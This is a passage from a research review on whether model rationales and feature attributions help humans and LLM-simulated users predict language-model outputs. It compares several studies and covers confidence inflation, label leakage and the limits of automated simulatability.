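Here the rationale supports either answer. The change removes the objection about shape and weight, which suggests a yes, but the Oscars still have a different purpose and could still be damaged, which suggests a no. In a dialogue, the participant could ask which objection mattered most.

The benefit of a rationale is simulation accuracy with it minus simulation accuracy without it. According to Hong and Roth, Chen and colleagues tested simulation only with explanations, so they had no baseline for measuring this benefit.

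A dialogue version of this test would also need a rule against asking the model the changed question, because participants could otherwise get the answer without predicting it. The rule would have to allow other questions, such as whether the weight of the pins mattered.

### More confidence, but hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth asked people to predict how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would answer yes/no questions from the StrategyQA collection. These questions depend on unstated facts, as in "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The researchers chose 50 questions and made seven altered versions of each. Three language models each wrote one version freely. The other four versions followed procedures based on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people take a sentence to mean.

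The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, they saw the starter question, GPT-4's answer and the changed question. In the second phase, they also saw the rationale. They had to guess every time, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and write down their reasoning.

| Kind of change | Example | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
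|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger" | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Flipped condition | The modified Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Free rewriting (average of three versions) | | 53% | 53% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The paper's counts imply about 700 predictions per phase, and if these were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, no group saw the questions twice without explanations. Accuracy barely changed on the freely rewritten questions, so the human results don't support the abstract's claim that rationales "consistently improve" accuracy for humans as well as for language models.

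Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, where 3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 meant "confident", but they still got more than a third of the questions wrong when there were only two possible answers. This is a more direct sign of false confidence than a high helpfulness rating, because participants were rating how well they could predict the model, which is what the test measured.

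On flipped conditions, people predicted the model's answers less accurately than chance. GPT-4 wrote these questions under instructions to make the opposite answer true, but in the paper's larger question sets, the explained models changed their answers only 53% of the time. Participants may have expected the model to change its answer to fit the new condition, when it often kept its original answer.

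Participants' written reasons suggest that a rationale helped most when it stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. One participant read that programmes provide free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. When the changed question was nearly the same as the original, people predicted the same answer, and the rationale didn't help.

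Other rationales didn't cover the change. One participant read that something was possible "if all conditions align", then had to predict whether a dealer could still buy a Boeing 737-800 after the conditions changed. A follow-up question might have helped. Some rationales also led people to change a right guess to a wrong one. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

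### Simulated users gained more, partly by guessing more often

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two simulated users, which are language models that predict in a person's place. Researchers also call them judges or simulators. The two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. With GPT-4's step-by-step rationales, GPT-4.1's accuracy, averaged over the seven kinds of change, rose from 54% to 70%, a gain of 16 points compared with two for people.

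The comparison is unfair because the simulated users could decline to guess, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 guessed on 64% of questions without a rationale and on 81% with one. When it did guess, it was right 84% of the time without a rationale and 86% with one. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, the rationales would have raised its accuracy from about 72% to 79%, less than half of the reported gain.

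The rationales did give the simulated users some useful information. Without them, these models tended to predict that the explained model would repeat its first answer. When that answer was wrong and a language model had freely rewritten the question, GPT-4.1 was 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict a repeat if it was given GPT-4's rationales. The rationale for a wrong answer may contain a visible mistake, and a reader who spots it can work out how it will affect the next answer.

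Simulated users were poor at reproducing individual people's predictions. Random guessing would match a participant's yes/no prediction 50% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched about 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 57% across the paper's detailed results.

### Rationales against attributions

A second paper by Hong and Roth, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compares rationales with feature attributions. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions instead of people. The models being explained were small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages or replied that the passage didn't contain the answer. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini was given the model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other.

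To make the two types comparable, the researchers put the attributions into words. An attribution tool changed parts of the passage and measured how much this affected the answer. The researchers then inserted the most influential sentence or word into a template. For the question of who patented a certain engine in 1805, the word-level explanation was that the most important token was "Arthur", while the sentence-level explanation quoted the whole sentence about the British engineer Arthur Woolf.

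The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Short justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
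| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning ranked first for all three models. For Llama 3, it corrected 332 wrong predictions and made 43 right ones wrong. The more fluent rewording of the attributions did much worse than the plain quotation.

But a different model's reasoning helped almost as much. GPT-5-mini gained 21.5 points on average from reading the explained model's own reasoning about the starter question, and 19.6 from reading another model's reasoning about the same question. Only about two points therefore seem to come from learning how the explained model behaves. The rest probably comes from information about the passage that would help anyone answer the question.

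Sentence attributions raise the same problem. According to the paper, GPT-5-mini could see the passage, but the printed prompts don't include it. If the passage was missing, a quoted sentence would have helped just by supplying some of the facts. In one example, GPT-5-mini had no explanation and predicted that the explained model would say an office was founded in 1890, but that model replied that the passage didn't give the date. A predictor is more likely to invent a date like that if it can't check the passage.

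The choice of sentence mattered. For Llama 3, the sentence selected by the attribution tool added 16.9 points, while a random sentence from the passage added only 4.5. However, when another language model, DeepSeek-R1, made the predictions, the selected sentence added 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each explained model, and this one did have the passage. Adding sentence attributions to the training data changed its accuracy by no more than a point, while adding step-by-step reasoning improved it by 15.3 points for Llama 3 and 3.3 for Mistral. Training on explanations is different from reading one before guessing, but the attributions' advantage disappeared here too.

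Human studies could not have produced such a precise ranking. In InterroLang, people's guesses were also most accurate after rationales, but there were too few guesses to distinguish the effects of different explanation types, and Hase and Bansal's human tests didn't include rationales. The short justification and the single word, the nearest equivalents to InterroLang's rationales and word attributions, helped GPT-5-mini only a little or not at all. InterroLang didn't include anything like the step-by-step reasoning at the top of the table. That first place also depends on the task, since step-by-step reasoning and short justifications helped GPT-4.1 about equally in the StrategyQA study (by 15 and 16 points across all the explained models).

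### Combining explanation types

Like *Mediators*, Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues for combining explanation types. Sun and colleagues use highlighted words, whose faithfulness is easier to test, to improve written rationales. Their system G-TEx finds the words or phrases that most influenced a model, links them in a graph and trains the model to write rationales guided by the graph. They test a rationale's faithfulness by inserting a word into the input. If the output changes, the rationale should mention that word. G-TEx did better on this test than a model trained without the graph, and human raters slightly preferred its rationales. Highlighting links between words worked better when the model had to compare two sentences, while highlighting single words worked better when it had to pick the more sensible of two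 statements.

A related system, CLUE, points to agreements and conflicts in the evidence to explain why a fact-checking model is uncertain. One version directs the model's attention to the relevant phrases, and the other lists them in its instructions. The first produced more faithful explanations, but people rated the second more helpful.

These systems merge two types of explanation, highlights and a rationale, into a single text, whereas a dialogue can show them one after another. The merged explanation is shorter, but users can't see whether the highlights and the rationale conflict. Neither system's human ratings measure whether people could predict the model's output better.

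The thesis also includes a user study of fact-checking, in which people accepted or declined a model's verdict instead of predicting it. Some participants had rationales, but 64% of all participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. Participants didn't find explanations of the verdict clearly more or less useful than explanations of the model's uncertainty.

### How a simulated user can bypass the explanation

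With simulated users, researchers can test far more explanations than people could read, but only if the simulated users make use of the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do. Feldhus and Wang, who developed InterroLang, also worked on the study. The simulated user's prompt contains the following.

1. A description of the task and the possible labels, such as dentist, physician and surgeon for short biographies.
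2. Twenty example texts with the labels that the explained classifier gave them.
3. Explanations of the classifier's behaviour, either in general or on those examples.
4. A new text without a label or an explanation. The simulated user predicts the classifier's label.

For baselines, the researchers left out the explanations and, in some tests, the examples too. They used six datasets and four language models of at most 15 billion parameters, and chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. The explanations were LIME attributions, rationales from a small language model, or concepts. A concept is a pattern inside the classifier that researchers describe with a few words, such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth".

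For three of the four simulated users, concepts generally added one to three points. LIME clearly helped only one of them, and rationales helped none. The fourth, Llama 3.1, did worse with explanations.

Simulated users had little need for the explanations because they could classify the texts themselves. Given only the task description and the label names, they predicted the classifier's output with over 70% accuracy on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, because the classifier was wrong on half the texts, so they must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). They had no information about the classifier, so they presumably found the same texts misleading.

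The simulated users' predictions also changed little from one prompt to another. Any two versions of the prompt, including the one with no examples or explanations, produced the same label for 77% to 90% of texts. On long film reviews, simulated users given only the label names matched the review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but simulated users matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time with any version of the prompt. They were judging the reviews themselves and ignoring the classifier. Explicitly telling them to reproduce the classifier's output, even if they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

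Poor explanations could therefore score as well as good ones. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist label with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against that label. Both methods scored 71.2% on average.

Poché and colleagues leave open the possibility that simulated users sometimes read explanations. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge helped less. Larger models that reason before answering might also follow explanations more closely, but they would be better at classifying the texts too, which would make the shortcut easier.

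An earlier version of the test replaced the label names with codes such as "Class_1" to block this shortcut. To check whether this worked, the researchers wrote an explanation that gave each code's real name and nothing about how the classifier makes decisions. It scored 2.2 points higher than the best real explanation and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the label names were visible, it added only 0.2 points. This is another form of label leakage, because the explanation reveals what the codes mean instead of revealing the output.

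The researchers propose several controls:

- Include more texts that the explained model gets wrong.
- Add an explanation that deliberately leaks the labels, to check that the ranking doesn't reward leakage.
- Use several simulated users, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test on enough samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
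- Choose tasks that are new or difficult enough that general knowledge won't solve them.

Swapping in another model's reasoning, as Hong and Roth did, would be a useful addition. If the swapped version helps nearly as much, most of the gain doesn't come from information about the explained model.

### When simulated users can replace people

Simulated users are good enough for much of the work before a human study. They can check rationales for label leakage, as a language model did for Hase and colleagues. They can also compare many wordings on thousands of items, so researchers need to test only a few on people. With the controls above, a large gain shows that an explanation contains usable information, but a small gain is harder to interpret because the simulated user may have ignored an explanation that a person would have found useful.

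Simulated users can't yet replace people in measuring how much an explanation helps, or even where it helps most. In the StrategyQA study, people gained most on questions with added context (six points), where GPT-4.1 gained only one point from step-by-step rationales. On questions with changed quantities, people gained two points, while GPT-4.1 gained 23, largely by guessing more often. Simulated users also have the whole prompt available, so they don't test whether people will remember 16 examples or can follow a long report.

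In a dialogue, the simulated user would also have to decide what to ask and when to stop. People's questions often come from misunderstandings that a language model is unlikely to share, such as believing that a heatmap shows an animal's body heat. A simulated user that never makes this mistake can't show whether a conversation corrects it. Before using simulated users to compare a dialogue with a static report, researchers should run the same comparison with people on some of the items and check that both groups do better with the same format, and by a similar margin.
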